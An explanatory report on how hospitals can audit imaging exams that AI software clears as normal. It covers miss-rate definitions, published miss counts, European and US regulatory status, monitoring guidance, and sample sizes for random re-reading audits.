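# Random and enriched sampling audits of imaging exams that AI has cleared as normal

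## What is an AI-cleared normal exam, and why re-read some of them?

An AI-cleared exam is an imaging exam, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, that software reports as normal and that no radiologist reads in routine care. Two products are certified in Europe for this use, one for chest X-rays and one for breast screening. The argument for them is that radiologists are scarce, and the time they take to confirm normal images leaves them less time for doubtful ones. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although Vara, the Berlin company behind the breast product, estimates that about 97% of mammograms are normal.

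Some cleared exams will contain disease. A hospital can estimate how many by having radiologists re-read a sample of them and count the cases the software missed. The sample may be random, or it may be enriched with exams that seem more likely to contain disease. Disease is rare in screening and rarer still among exams that software has sorted as normal, so an audit of either kind that is too small will usually find nothing, even if the system is failing.

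### From a score to a report

The software gives each exam an AI score, and a higher score means a more suspicious exam. Whoever configures the system sets a clearing threshold. A site may want its own threshold, or one for each type of scanner. If an exam scores below the threshold, the software issues a normal report and the exam leaves the radiologists' list. All other exams go to a radiologist as before, and many of them turn out to be normal. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes such a system, which researchers have tested in retrospective simulation. The software reads first and labels the low-scoring exams BI-RADS 1, the standard category for a negative mammogram.

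Raising the threshold clears more exams and saves more reading time, but it also clears more exams of patients who have disease. There is no agreed way to balance these effects. *Triage with AI*, a 2025 preprint, proposes a framework for doing so, and its analysis uses scores from Mirai, an open-source model, for 114,229 screening mammograms.

Oxipit set a cautious threshold for ChestLink, its chest X-ray product. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink sends an X-ray to the hospital's radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality, and in most such cases the radiologist finds the patient healthy. AuntMinnie reported on a Danish study of X-rays from 1,529 patients. Radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink would have cleared 120 of those, leaving the other 309 for a radiologist to read.

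### The measures in one table

The table below uses invented but plausible figures for a breast screening programme that examines 100,000 women. The AI's threshold is set so that it clears half of their exams as normal.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-cleared | 15 | 49,985 | 50,000 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 585 | 49,415 | 50,000 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

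Prevalence is the share of all exams that contain the disease, here 600 in 100,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased exams that the software sends on to a radiologist, here 585 of 600, or 97.5%. Specificity is the share of disease-free exams that it clears, here 49,985 of 99,400, or about 50%. That specificity would be very poor for a radiologist, but for clearing software it mostly measures how much work the system saves, since a radiologist still reads the exams it doesn't clear.

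The 15 exams in the top left cell are misses, which are AI-cleared exams that contain a finding that should have been reported. The miss rate, also called the false omission rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of AI-cleared exams. In this example it is 15 in 50,000, or 3 per 10,000. People easily confuse it with one minus sensitivity, which divides the same 15 misses by the 600 cancers and gives 2.5%, about 80 times larger. Radiologists who re-read cleared exams for an audit see only the top row of the table. They can estimate the miss rate from that row, but to calculate sensitivity they also need the number of cancers found in the second row.

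Where disease is common, the proportion of cleared exams that are abnormal can be higher than the proportion of abnormal exams that the AI misses. Most of the X-rays in the Danish study were abnormal, so a sensitivity of 99.1% still implies roughly ten abnormal exams among some 130 cleared ones. Yet Louis Plesner, who led the study, said in a news release quoted by AuntMinnie that the group could not find one X-ray on which the algorithm had made a major mistake. Whether those ten count as misses depends on what a radiologist ought to have reported, and auditors have to settle that definition before re-reading starts.

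The miss rate also depends on prevalence. If the number of cancers in the table doubled to 1,200 while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would miss 30 cancers and the miss rate would rise to about 6 per 10,000. A rising miss rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the software has got worse.

Two further measures, power and the false alarm rate, describe the audit rather than the software. The baseline is the miss rate that the hospital accepted when it put the system into use, and a meaningful rise is the increase over baseline that the audit is designed to detect. Power is the chance that the audit raises an alarm when the meaningful rise has happened. The false alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when the miss rate is still at baseline.

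Suppose the baseline miss rate is 3 per 10,000 cleared exams, and the hospital wants to detect a doubling. Radiologists re-read 1,000 cleared exams picked at random, and the hospital raises an alarm if they find at least one miss. Assuming the radiologists overlook nothing, the audit would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. Its power would be about 45%, so it would fail to detect a real doubling more often than not.

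### Why misses drop out of sight

In most current uses of imaging AI, both a radiologist and the software assess every exam, so their disagreements accumulate without a separate audit. Vara's *The Difference is in the Data*, for example, describes how the company constantly monitors interactions between radiologists and its AI and holds review sessions every quarter.

A radiologist still reads the exams that the software flags, so false alarms come to light, but nobody reads the exams it clears, which are the ones where it can miss a cancer. A missed cancer may surface months later as a symptom or at the next screening round, and somebody then has to check the old images to establish whether it was already visible. Some misses will never be traced to the cleared exam.

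The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised a related difficulty in April 2026, when it refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale. The company Harrison.ai had petitioned for the exemption, arguing in part that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that an individual patient's true disease state may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The FDA was writing about software whose users have the images in front of them, and its objection is much stronger when no user sees the images.

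### Where regulators permit clearing

Oxipit (2022) announced in March 2022 that ChestLink had received a CE mark, the European certification required for sale. The certificate puts ChestLink in Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites, and Oxipit reported "zero clinically relevant errors" (*First autonomous AI medical imaging application*). A new site goes through three phases. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's old images to see what share it could clear. Next, the software drafts reports that radiologists and Oxipit's own medical staff check. In the third phase, the software reports alone, and the hospital gets an analytics page listing the exams that the software reported. Staff can use this list to trace a decision but not to judge whether it was right, and Oxipit does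 not describe any re-reading after the checking phase. The Swedish imaging company Sectra has owned Oxipit since April 2026 (Sectra, *Oxipit*).

Breast screening followed in September 2026. Vara (2026) announced a Class IIb certificate for "autonomous triage", which allows the software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate allows the company to offer this to screening programmes across Europe, but Vara does not expect them to adopt it immediately because national guidelines do not yet cover it.

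Vara cites PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany, as part of its evidence. According to MedTech Dive, the study compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI. PRAIM is therefore good evidence of how the software performs on ordinary mammograms, but weaker evidence of how a programme performs once radiologists have stopped looking at half of them.

No further approval of this kind seems to have followed by early December 2026. An earlier product, Lunit's chest X-ray software, is a borderline case. It received a CE mark in May 2025 with a feature that AuntMinnie's *Lunit updates chest x-ray software, secures CE mark* calls "autoreporting for high-confidence normal cases". But Lunit (2025) presents the product as support for radiologists, so the feature may only draft reports for them to sign.

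The United States is stricter. FDA rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, define a class of triage software that moves urgent images up the list but "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The official text in the Federal Register (2020) makes the standard of care "the default option for all cases". Software that clears exams would need a different authorisation, which the FDA appears not to have granted in radiology. Mammograms present a further obstacle, because eCFR's *Quality standards* set licensing and certification requirements for the physicians who interpret them, which presumes that a physician does the interpreting.

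Nothing the FDA did in 2026 changed this. January guidance keeps software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis under FDA oversight, according to the American College of Radiology. In June the agency gave breakthrough designation, a status that speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two generative AI devices that write chest X-ray reports. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes one of them, Aidoc's First Read, as producing preliminary text. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) explains that the reports are drafts for a radiologist to review.

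### Vara's monitoring system

Vara attributes its certificate as much to a monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), as to the algorithm. The company presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Vara says ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point (in effect its clearing threshold) and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. Elsewhere, Vara adds the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, which is the share of women the programme calls back for more tests. When the signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading.

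Vara does not publish the limits or mention re-reading a sample of cleared exams, and no other public account of ATMON seems to mention re-reading either. The company may well re-read some exams without publicizing it. If it does not, it relies entirely on the signals it names, and the table above suggests how well they would work.

If the misses doubled from 15 to 30, radiologists would receive 570 cancers instead of 585, and if they found all of them, the detection rate would fall by less than 3%. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 24 from one group of 100,000 women to the next, so the doubling would be hidden by normal variation. ATMON ought to catch a sudden, large failure, such as a new scanner shifting all the scores, because the share of exams below the threshold would change within days. It looks poorly suited to detecting a slow rise in misses, which is what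 a re-reading sample is for.

### What British guidance asks of hospitals

The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for radiologists in the United Kingdom, published *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* in March 2026. The guidance asks each hospital department to keep an inventory of its AI devices, name a person responsible for monitoring them, and report adverse incidents to the national regulator. Departments should also track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, and watch for shifts in the patient population and for the effects of new scanners or software.

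The College recommends regularly auditing AI output against a reference standard. Ideally that standard is pathology or the patient's final outcome, but the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging may be used instead. The main text gives no sample size. According to an appendix, local governance meetings should set the frequency of audits, the sample size and the thresholds for action in proportion to clinical risk and workload.

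The same appendix gives the example of auditing software that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Staff run the audit first in shadow mode, with the AI's results hidden from clinicians, and again once the software is live. In the simpler version, they check every X-ray that the AI flagged. This finds false positives but no misses, because a missed pneumothorax has no flag. In the fuller version, staff use text-searching software to find radiology reports that mention a pneumothorax, then compare them with the AI's findings. A pneumothorax that appears in the report but not in the AI's output is a miss. Ideally, an expert radiologist settles any disagreements between the two.

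The College's method is sensible for software that works beside a radiologist, though it counts a pneumothorax that both overlooked as a correct negative. It fails for AI-cleared exams because the software issued the only report, so comparing its result with that report would show perfect agreement no matter how many abnormalities it missed. To use the method on these exams, a department must first have radiologists read some of them.

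In the appendix, the Royal College of Radiologists also suggests that if disagreement over pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% across two consecutive audits, the department should review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The rate of disagreement between two readers is different from the miss rate and much higher. In the breast screening table, a doubling of misses raises the miss rate from 0.03% to 0.06%, and an audit that can detect a rise of five percentage points has almost no chance of detecting such a small change.

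## How many misses are there among AI-cleared exams, and what rise matters?

The breast screening table above used an invented rate of 3 misses per 10,000 cleared exams. Published counts range from less than 2 per 10,000 for mammograms to more than 4,000 per 10,000 for hospital chest X-rays. Prevalence and the clearing threshold explain part of the difference. The rest comes from disagreement about what counts as a miss.

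### The formula

Write p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The AI wrongly clears a share p(1 − Se) of all exams and correctly clears a share (1 − p)Sp. Dividing the wrongly cleared exams by all cleared exams gives

miss rate = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

The denominator of the miss rate is the share of the workload that the AI removes. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that this share is close to the specificity when disease is very rare. The miss rate in screening is therefore roughly p(1 − Se)/Sp. With the figures from the breast table, that is 0.006 × 0.025 ÷ 0.503, or about 3 per 10,000.

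Doubling either the prevalence of cancer or the share of cancers that the AI misses doubles the miss rate among cleared exams. Radiologists who re-read only cleared exams therefore cannot tell whether a rise in misses comes from higher prevalence or lower sensitivity. The number of cancers found among the exams that the AI sends on can distinguish the two. In the breast table, doubling prevalence would raise that number from 585 to 1,170, while a fall in sensitivity from 97.5% to 95% would lower it to 570.

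### Breast screening: the PRAIM count

The best count for mammograms comes from PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites in support of its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for tests.

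Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to read in Vara's viewer, which showed the AI's results, or in their usual one. At least one reader used Vara's viewer for 260,739 women, and the other 201,079 formed the comparison group. The choice was far from random, because some radiologists read the exams tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The team changed its analysis plan to correct for this. The selection weakens the comparison between the two groups but matters much less for counting cancers among the tagged exams, since the software scored every exam in both groups.

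The software tagged 262,055 of the 461,818 exams (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists still read all the tagged exams, recalled some of the women, and confirmed cancer in 45. If the software had cleared these exams instead of tagging them, those 45 women would have received normal reports, a miss rate of 1.7 per 10,000 cleared exams.

A baseline estimated from only 45 cancers is imprecise. If the count is treated as Poisson, the usual model for rare events, the 95% interval is about 33 to 60 cancers, or 1.3 to 2.3 per 10,000. The rate is also an average over several versions of the software, because Vara updated the AI models three times during the study. Vara staff co-wrote the paper.

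Smaller studies can do little to narrow the interval. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which the AI took about two-thirds of exams off the radiologists' list. At PRAIM's rate, those 21,000 or so exams would contain three or four misses.

### Why 45 is a lower bound

PRAIM's count leaves out every cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. Such a cancer may later appear as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Eisemann and colleagues required only 200 days of follow-up and left interval cancers to an analysis after two to three years.

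A Norwegian study of the same company's software suggests how many misses there might be. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran the software on about a million old screening exams and linked them to cancers diagnosed in the following two years. The half of exams with the lowest AI scores contained 21 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 0.4 per 10,000. Adding interval cancers brought the total to 363, or 7 per 10,000. The lowest-scoring 70% of exams contained 107 cancers found at screening, or 1.5 per 10,000, and 732 with interval cancers included, or 10 per 10,000.

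PRAIM's threshold lies between those two, so its true number of cancers was probably several times 45. Many of those cancers would not be misses, though, because a miss here means a finding that somebody should have reported, and some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the screening images of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 82 and classed the other 37 as potentially missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted earlier.

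If between 20% and 31% of the Norwegian interval cancers were visible at screening, the rate of visible misses would be about 2 per 10,000 in the lowest-scoring half and about 4 per 10,000 in the lowest-scoring 70%. Even these rates may be too high, because cancers that the AI scores low tend to be hard for people to see too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a 2026 review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists judged that 12 of the 19 with low AI scores had shown nothing at screening, compared with 7 of the 27 with higher scores.

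Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, have names for the two ways of counting. Their gross false omission rate includes every cancer among the cleared exams. Their net rate includes only those that a radiologist would have caught in ordinary practice. They applied both to the 114,229 Mirai-scored American mammograms mentioned earlier:

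| Share of exams cleared | Exams cleared | All cancers (gross) | Cancers a radiologist recalled (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 41,127 | 49 (12 per 10,000) | 30 (7 per 10,000) |
| 75% | 85,220 | 223 (26 per 10,000) | 141 (17 per 10,000) |

Mirai is a risk model, and its miss rates are much higher than those of Vara's software, so the table is a poor guide to what a certified product would miss. It does show that changing the threshold to clear twice as many exams more than doubled the miss rate, and so more than quadrupled the number of cancers missed.

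PRAIM's 1.7 per 10,000 is a net rate, which is the right kind for an audit because a radiologist who re-reads a cleared exam can find only what a radiologist can see. The gross rate better measures how many women with cancer received a normal result, but a hospital can learn it only by waiting for diagnoses. Comparing an audit's net count with a gross baseline would make the software look several times safer than it is.

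### Hospital chest X-rays

Miss rates are very different for chest X-rays in hospitals. The Danish study of ChestLink mentioned earlier, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), used consecutive X-rays that four hospitals took in January 2020. Three thoracic radiologists labeled them. The AI would have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 10 were abnormal, including 1 that was critical. That is a miss rate of 7.7% if any abnormality counts and 0.8% if only critical ones do. Because the 0.8% is based on a single patient, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

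RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a second Danish study, which tested another commercial product at different thresholds. The study used X-rays from 1,961 patients, 63% of which had a notable finding. At sensitivities of 98% or more, the product correctly cleared 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays. These figures imply about 1 miss among 180 cleared exams at the strictest setting, with a sensitivity of 99.9%, and about 25 among 410 at the loosest, a rate roughly ten times higher.

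For people without symptoms the rates are far lower. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, and the three largest all work out near 1 miss per 1,000 cleared exams:

| Dataset | Misses / cleared exams | Misses per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 290 / 315,491 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
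| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 749 / 936,252 | 0.8 | 96.2% |
| India, general population | 1,011 / 1,010,825 | 1.0 | 66.7% |

In the Indian dataset, the software cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet its miss rate among cleared exams was about 1 in 1,000, similar to the Russian software's. Only 3 in 1,000 of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so even poor software would miss few. A low miss rate therefore doesn't prove that the software is good. An auditor also needs to know what the rate would be if the software did nothing useful, which for the Indian data is 3 per 1,000.

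Vasilev and colleagues calculated most of the counts behind these figures from published percentages, and rated the Indian and Emirati studies at high risk of bias. Their reconstructed counts for one Dutch study also differ from those published in the study itself. The order of magnitude is probably right, since it is the same in three very large datasets, but 0.8 and 1.0 per 1,000 are too uncertain to use as precise baselines.

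### What counts as a miss

The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) best shows how much the number of misses depends on what counts as a miss. It covered 1,670 chest X-rays from two hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted them into five grades: normal, clinically irrelevant (such as a pacemaker or other device), clinically relevant (such as an enlarged heart), urgent (such as consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung), and critical (such as a pneumothorax). The team then ran Lunit's software, which Lunit had not designed to clear normal X-rays, at a cautious threshold and at Lunit's default.

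| A miss is any finding that is ... | Cautious threshold (314 cleared) | Default threshold (753 cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| abnormal | 60 (19.1%) | 311 (41.3%) |
| clinically relevant or worse | 15 (4.8%) | 109 (14.5%) |
| urgent or critical | 4 (1.3%) | 28 (3.7%) |
| critical | 0 | 0 |

CT confirmed only one of the four urgent misses at the cautious threshold, a mass beside the heart. Earlier and later CT scans showed that another, a small nodule, was a harmless lymph node. The other two were a small patch of possible infection without CT confirmation and suspected minor scarring from old tuberculosis. If a miss means an urgent finding that CT confirms, the rate is 1 in 314, or 0.3%. Changing the definition of a miss changes the rate about sixtyfold for the same 314 X-rays. If the threshold changes as well, the range is more than a hundredfold, from 0.3% to 41%.

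There is no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, so for now each hospital has to write its own. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note that a normal X-ray for a young patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that some changes are expected after an operation. They want a professional consensus or regulators to set the boundaries of normal, and manufacturers to disclose the criteria they used.

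The grades from the second Danish study are a reasonable starting point because they are based on what a doctor would do. A missed finding was clinically insignificant if the grading radiologist would report it but expect no action, and clinically significant if they would expect action. It was critical if they would immediately call the referring doctor or check whether the doctor already knew, or would explicitly ask for follow-up imaging. An audit that counts insignificant findings will have many misses to analyse, but a rise in that count may only mean, for example, that more patients have pacemakers.

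### What rise is meaningful

A doubling of misses is a large relative increase, but it would barely change the software's sensitivity. Radiologists in PRAIM detected 2,881 cancers, 45 of them in exams the software had tagged as normal, so its sensitivity for cancers that radiologists could find was 98.4%. If 90 of the 2,881 had been in those exams, sensitivity would have been 96.9%, about 1.6 percentage points lower.

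The absolute numbers are also small. If AI clears 57% of 100,000 screened women, PRAIM's rate implies about 10 misses, and doubling that rate would add another 10. *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that women in a randomised trial who had ordinary double reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, or 176 per 100,000. The extra 10 misses would add about 6% to that figure if all of them were diagnosed before the next screen.

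Someone responsible for a screening budget might conclude that a doubling of misses is tolerable, and PRAIM offers some support for this. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated a programme in which nobody read the tagged exams, the AI-supported group still had a cancer detection rate 16.7% higher than the comparison group. Their test for whether AI-supported reading was acceptable allowed detection to fall by up to 10%. Ten percent of 2,881 is 288 cancers, so misses could rise more than sixfold from 45 before they alone reached that limit.

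That argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the gain came from a separate function of the software, which alerts radiologists when they have judged a highly suspicious exam to be normal. A programme can keep those alerts whether or not it accepts more misses among cleared exams. A 10% margin may be reasonable for comparing two ways of running a whole programme, but as a limit for an audit of cleared exams it would let the software deteriorate badly before anyone had to act.

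A similar objection applies to using radiologists as the benchmark. In the ChestLink study, the original hospital reports identified 93.5% of critical X-rays, and the AI held back 99.8% of them. The AI could miss about 40 times as many critical X-rays before it did worse than the reports. But a hospital would surely want to know about a tenfold rise, because a change of that size suggests a fault that may be getting worse.

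The harm done by each miss also complicates the choice. The low-scoring cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening were fairly small. The invasive ones in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams had a median diameter of 10 mm, against 13 mm for those in the highest-scoring 3%. Women in Norway attend screening every two years, so missing such a cancer could delay diagnosis by up to two years unless symptoms appear sooner. The harm from that delay depends on how fast the tumour grows. The low-scoring interval cancers were more dangerous, with 39% in the highest grade, but radiologists had not found any of them at screening, and an audit might not have found them either.

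For chest X-rays, the number of misses can stay the same while the harm increases. RSNA reports that the AI's mistakes were on average more severe than the radiologists'. The lead author, Louis Plesner, attributed this to radiologists knowing the patient's clinical situation. Auditors should therefore grade each miss as well as count it. A single critical miss justifies an investigation whatever the rate. Auditors can reserve the statistical alarm for misses that are clinically significant but not critical, where a single case is weaker evidence of a problem.

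There is also a practical lower limit on the rise worth looking for. The true rate behind PRAIM's baseline of 1.7 per 10,000 could be a third higher because of chance in the original count. Detection rates at the ten Norwegian centres ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 per 1,000, so the same software could have a miss rate about 35% higher at one centre than at another. In PRAIM's AI-supported group, an estimated 9.3 cancers per 1,000 were detected in women at their first screening, 50% more than the 6.2 in returning women. An alarm set to detect a rise of 20% or 30% would mostly pick up changes in who came to be screened. A doubling is larger than these effects, but still small enough that most hospitals would want to know about it before it grew.

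### Two running examples

The sample-size calculations that follow use a doubling as the meaningful rise in both of these cases:

| | Breast screening | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is ... | a cancer that radiologists can find on re-reading and a biopsy confirms | a finding on which a radiologist would expect clinical action |
| Baseline | 1.7 per 10,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| After the meaningful rise | 3.4 per 10,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
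| Cleared exams per miss at baseline | about 5,800 | 1,000 |

The breast baseline is PRAIM's count, and the chest baseline is an illustrative figure that suits a site that X-rays mostly healthy people. A hospital with patients like those in the Dutch study could expect a rate ten or more times higher, and it should measure its own baseline while radiologists still read every exam.

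## How many exams must be re-read if the sample is uniformly random?

With a uniform random sample, detecting a doubling of misses takes about 53,000 re-reads in the breast example and about 9,100 in the chest example. These figures apply if the auditing radiologist spots every miss and the hospital looks at the result only once, at the end. Checking results as they come in can reduce the number of re-reads somewhat. The required sample size depends on how many misses the audit can expect to find, and hardly at all on how many exams the hospital clears. A large screening programme can therefore reach it by re-reading a small fraction of its exams, while a single site may not have enough exams.

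Auditors have to draw the sample at random from a complete list of cleared exams. A convenient batch, such as last Friday's exams, may all come from one scanner or one kind of patient. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, study a similar problem in algorithms that search health records for patients with a given disease. They note that researchers often use small convenience samples to estimate errors among the patients an algorithm did not flag, or leave those patients out altogether.

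### What a clean audit shows

Suppose radiologists re-read n randomly chosen exams and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, each exam has a chance of 1 − p of not being a miss, so the chance of a clean audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 per 1,000 takes about 3,000 re-reads with no misses, and ruling out a rate above 1.7 per 10,000 takes about 17,600.

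Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in medicine with a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for series of more than 30 patients, and any useful audit of cleared exams will include more than 30 exams.

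The 3 in the formula comes from a one-sided limit. Tang and colleagues use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in the upper tail, so the same reasoning gives 3.7/n. They also point out that the usual variance formula fails when a sample contains no misses. It gives a variance of zero, so an auditor who relied on it would report a miss rate of zero with no uncertainty.

A large enough audit that finds no misses is reassuring, but a hospital should not count on that result. If the chest software is working at its baseline of 1 miss per 1,000, radiologists who re-read 3,000 cleared X-rays will find three misses on average, and will find none only 5% of the time. Ruling out a doubling, to 2 per 1,000, takes only about 1,500 re-reads with no misses, but at baseline an audit of that size will find none only 22% of the time, so a hospital that required this result would fail acceptable software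 in more than three audits out of four.

Small audits, by contrast, usually find no misses whether or not the miss rate has doubled, as with the audit of 1,000 exams described earlier.

If the auditors find misses, they can replace the 3 with 4.7 for one miss, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Two misses in 3,000 re-reads, for example, give an upper limit of 2.1 per 1,000. That is slightly more than double the chest baseline, although the best estimate, 0.7 per 1,000, is below the baseline.

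### Testing for a rise

To detect a rise in the miss rate, the hospital needs to decide in advance how many misses will trigger an alarm. If the baseline miss rate is p₀ and the rise multiplies it by k, the auditors can expect np₀ misses in n re-reads at baseline and knp₀ after the rise. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of each count is the square root of its expected value.

Two requirements determine n. The first limits false alarms by placing the alarm z_a standard deviations above the count expected at baseline, at np₀ + z_a√(np₀). A false alarm rate of 5% makes z_a 1.645. The second secures the power by requiring the count expected after the rise to be z_b of its own standard deviations above the alarm, so that the alarm is at knp₀ − z_b√(knp₀). A power of 80% makes z_b 0.842. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

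n = (z_a + z_b√k)² / ((k − 1)² p₀)

The baseline rate p₀ appears only in the denominator, so halving it doubles the required sample. The size of the rise matters more, because k − 1 is squared. For a doubling of the rate (k = 2), the formula gives n = 8.0/p₀, or about 47,000 re-reads in the breast case and 8,000 in the chest case.

These figures are somewhat too low because the formula assumes the number of misses is normally distributed, but small counts are skewed and the alarm threshold must be a whole number. The exact method is to try each whole number c and look for a sample size at which c or more misses would occur at most 5% of the time at baseline and at least 80% of the time after the rise. For a doubling, the smallest threshold that works is 15 misses. The sample must be large enough to contain an average of 9.06 misses at baseline and 18.1 after the doubling. A threshold of 14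 narrowly fails because, at the sample size needed for 80% power, the false alarm rate is 5.2%.

The table gives the exact Poisson results for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power:

| Rise in misses | Alarm at | Misses expected at baseline | Re-reads if baseline is 1.7 per 10,000 | Re-reads if baseline is 1 per 1,000 | Re-reads if baseline is 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40 | 30.1 | 177,300 | 30,100 | 3,010 |
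| 2 times | 15 | 9.06 | 53,300 | 9,060 | 906 |
| 3 times | 7 | 3.03 | 17,800 | 3,030 | 303 |

At a baseline of 1 per 100, the binomial distribution is more accurate than the Poisson and gives slightly smaller samples. Hospitals with many sick patients may have a baseline that high, which makes a random audit quite practical there. A random audit is far harder in breast screening, where detecting a 50% rise would take more re-reads than most sites could supply in a decade.

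Industrial inspectors have long used the same kind of test. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting batches of manufactured goods, a plan has a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the largest number of defective items the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The chest audit for detecting a doubling of misses has a sample size of 9,060 exams and an acceptance number of 14. Inspectors judge a plan by its operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate. The chest audit would raise an alarm 4% of the time at baseline, 39% if misses rose by half, 80% if they doubled, and more than 99% if they tripled.

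A slightly larger sample can have less power. With 9,300 chest X-rays, an alarm threshold of 15 would exceed the 5% limit on false alarms, so the hospital would have to raise the threshold to 16, and power would drop to 76%. Power stays above 80% from about 10,200 re-reads upwards, so a hospital that cannot control exactly how many exams its radiologists re-read should plan for that number. Raising power to 90% takes about 12,400 re-reads in the chest case and 72,800 in the breast case.

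Tang and colleagues instead choose the smallest sample expected to give a sufficiently narrow confidence interval, which suits a hospital that wants to know the miss rate itself. This usually takes more re-reading than an alarm does. Radiologists would have to re-read about 90,000 exams to estimate the baseline breast miss rate to within half its value in either direction.

In breast screening, the re-read is also only the first step, because a biopsy must confirm a miss before it counts. In PRAIM, the German study behind the breast baseline, 5.1% of exams tagged normal went to a consensus conference and 1.2% led to a recall (Eisemann et al.). At those rates, 53,300 re-reads would lead to about 2,700 conferences and 620 recalls to find nine cancers.

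### When the baseline is wrong

The calculation treats the baseline as known, but PRAIM's figure could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 2.3 per 10,000. If the true baseline is 2.3, an audit of 53,300 exams with its alarm set at 15 will raise a false alarm about 25% of the time instead of 4%. If it is 1.3, the audit will detect a doubling only about 41% of the time.

The chest baseline is even less certain. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a search for missed findings in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists at two hospitals had already reported. AI software compared each image with its report, an outside radiologist reviewed the discrepancies, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 1.4 per 1,000. These were not AI-cleared exams, and the search could have overlooked findings that both the original radiologist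 and the AI missed. But if a hospital assumed a baseline of 1 per 1,000 and its true rate was 1.4, the audit of 9,060 exams would raise a false alarm almost 30% of the time.

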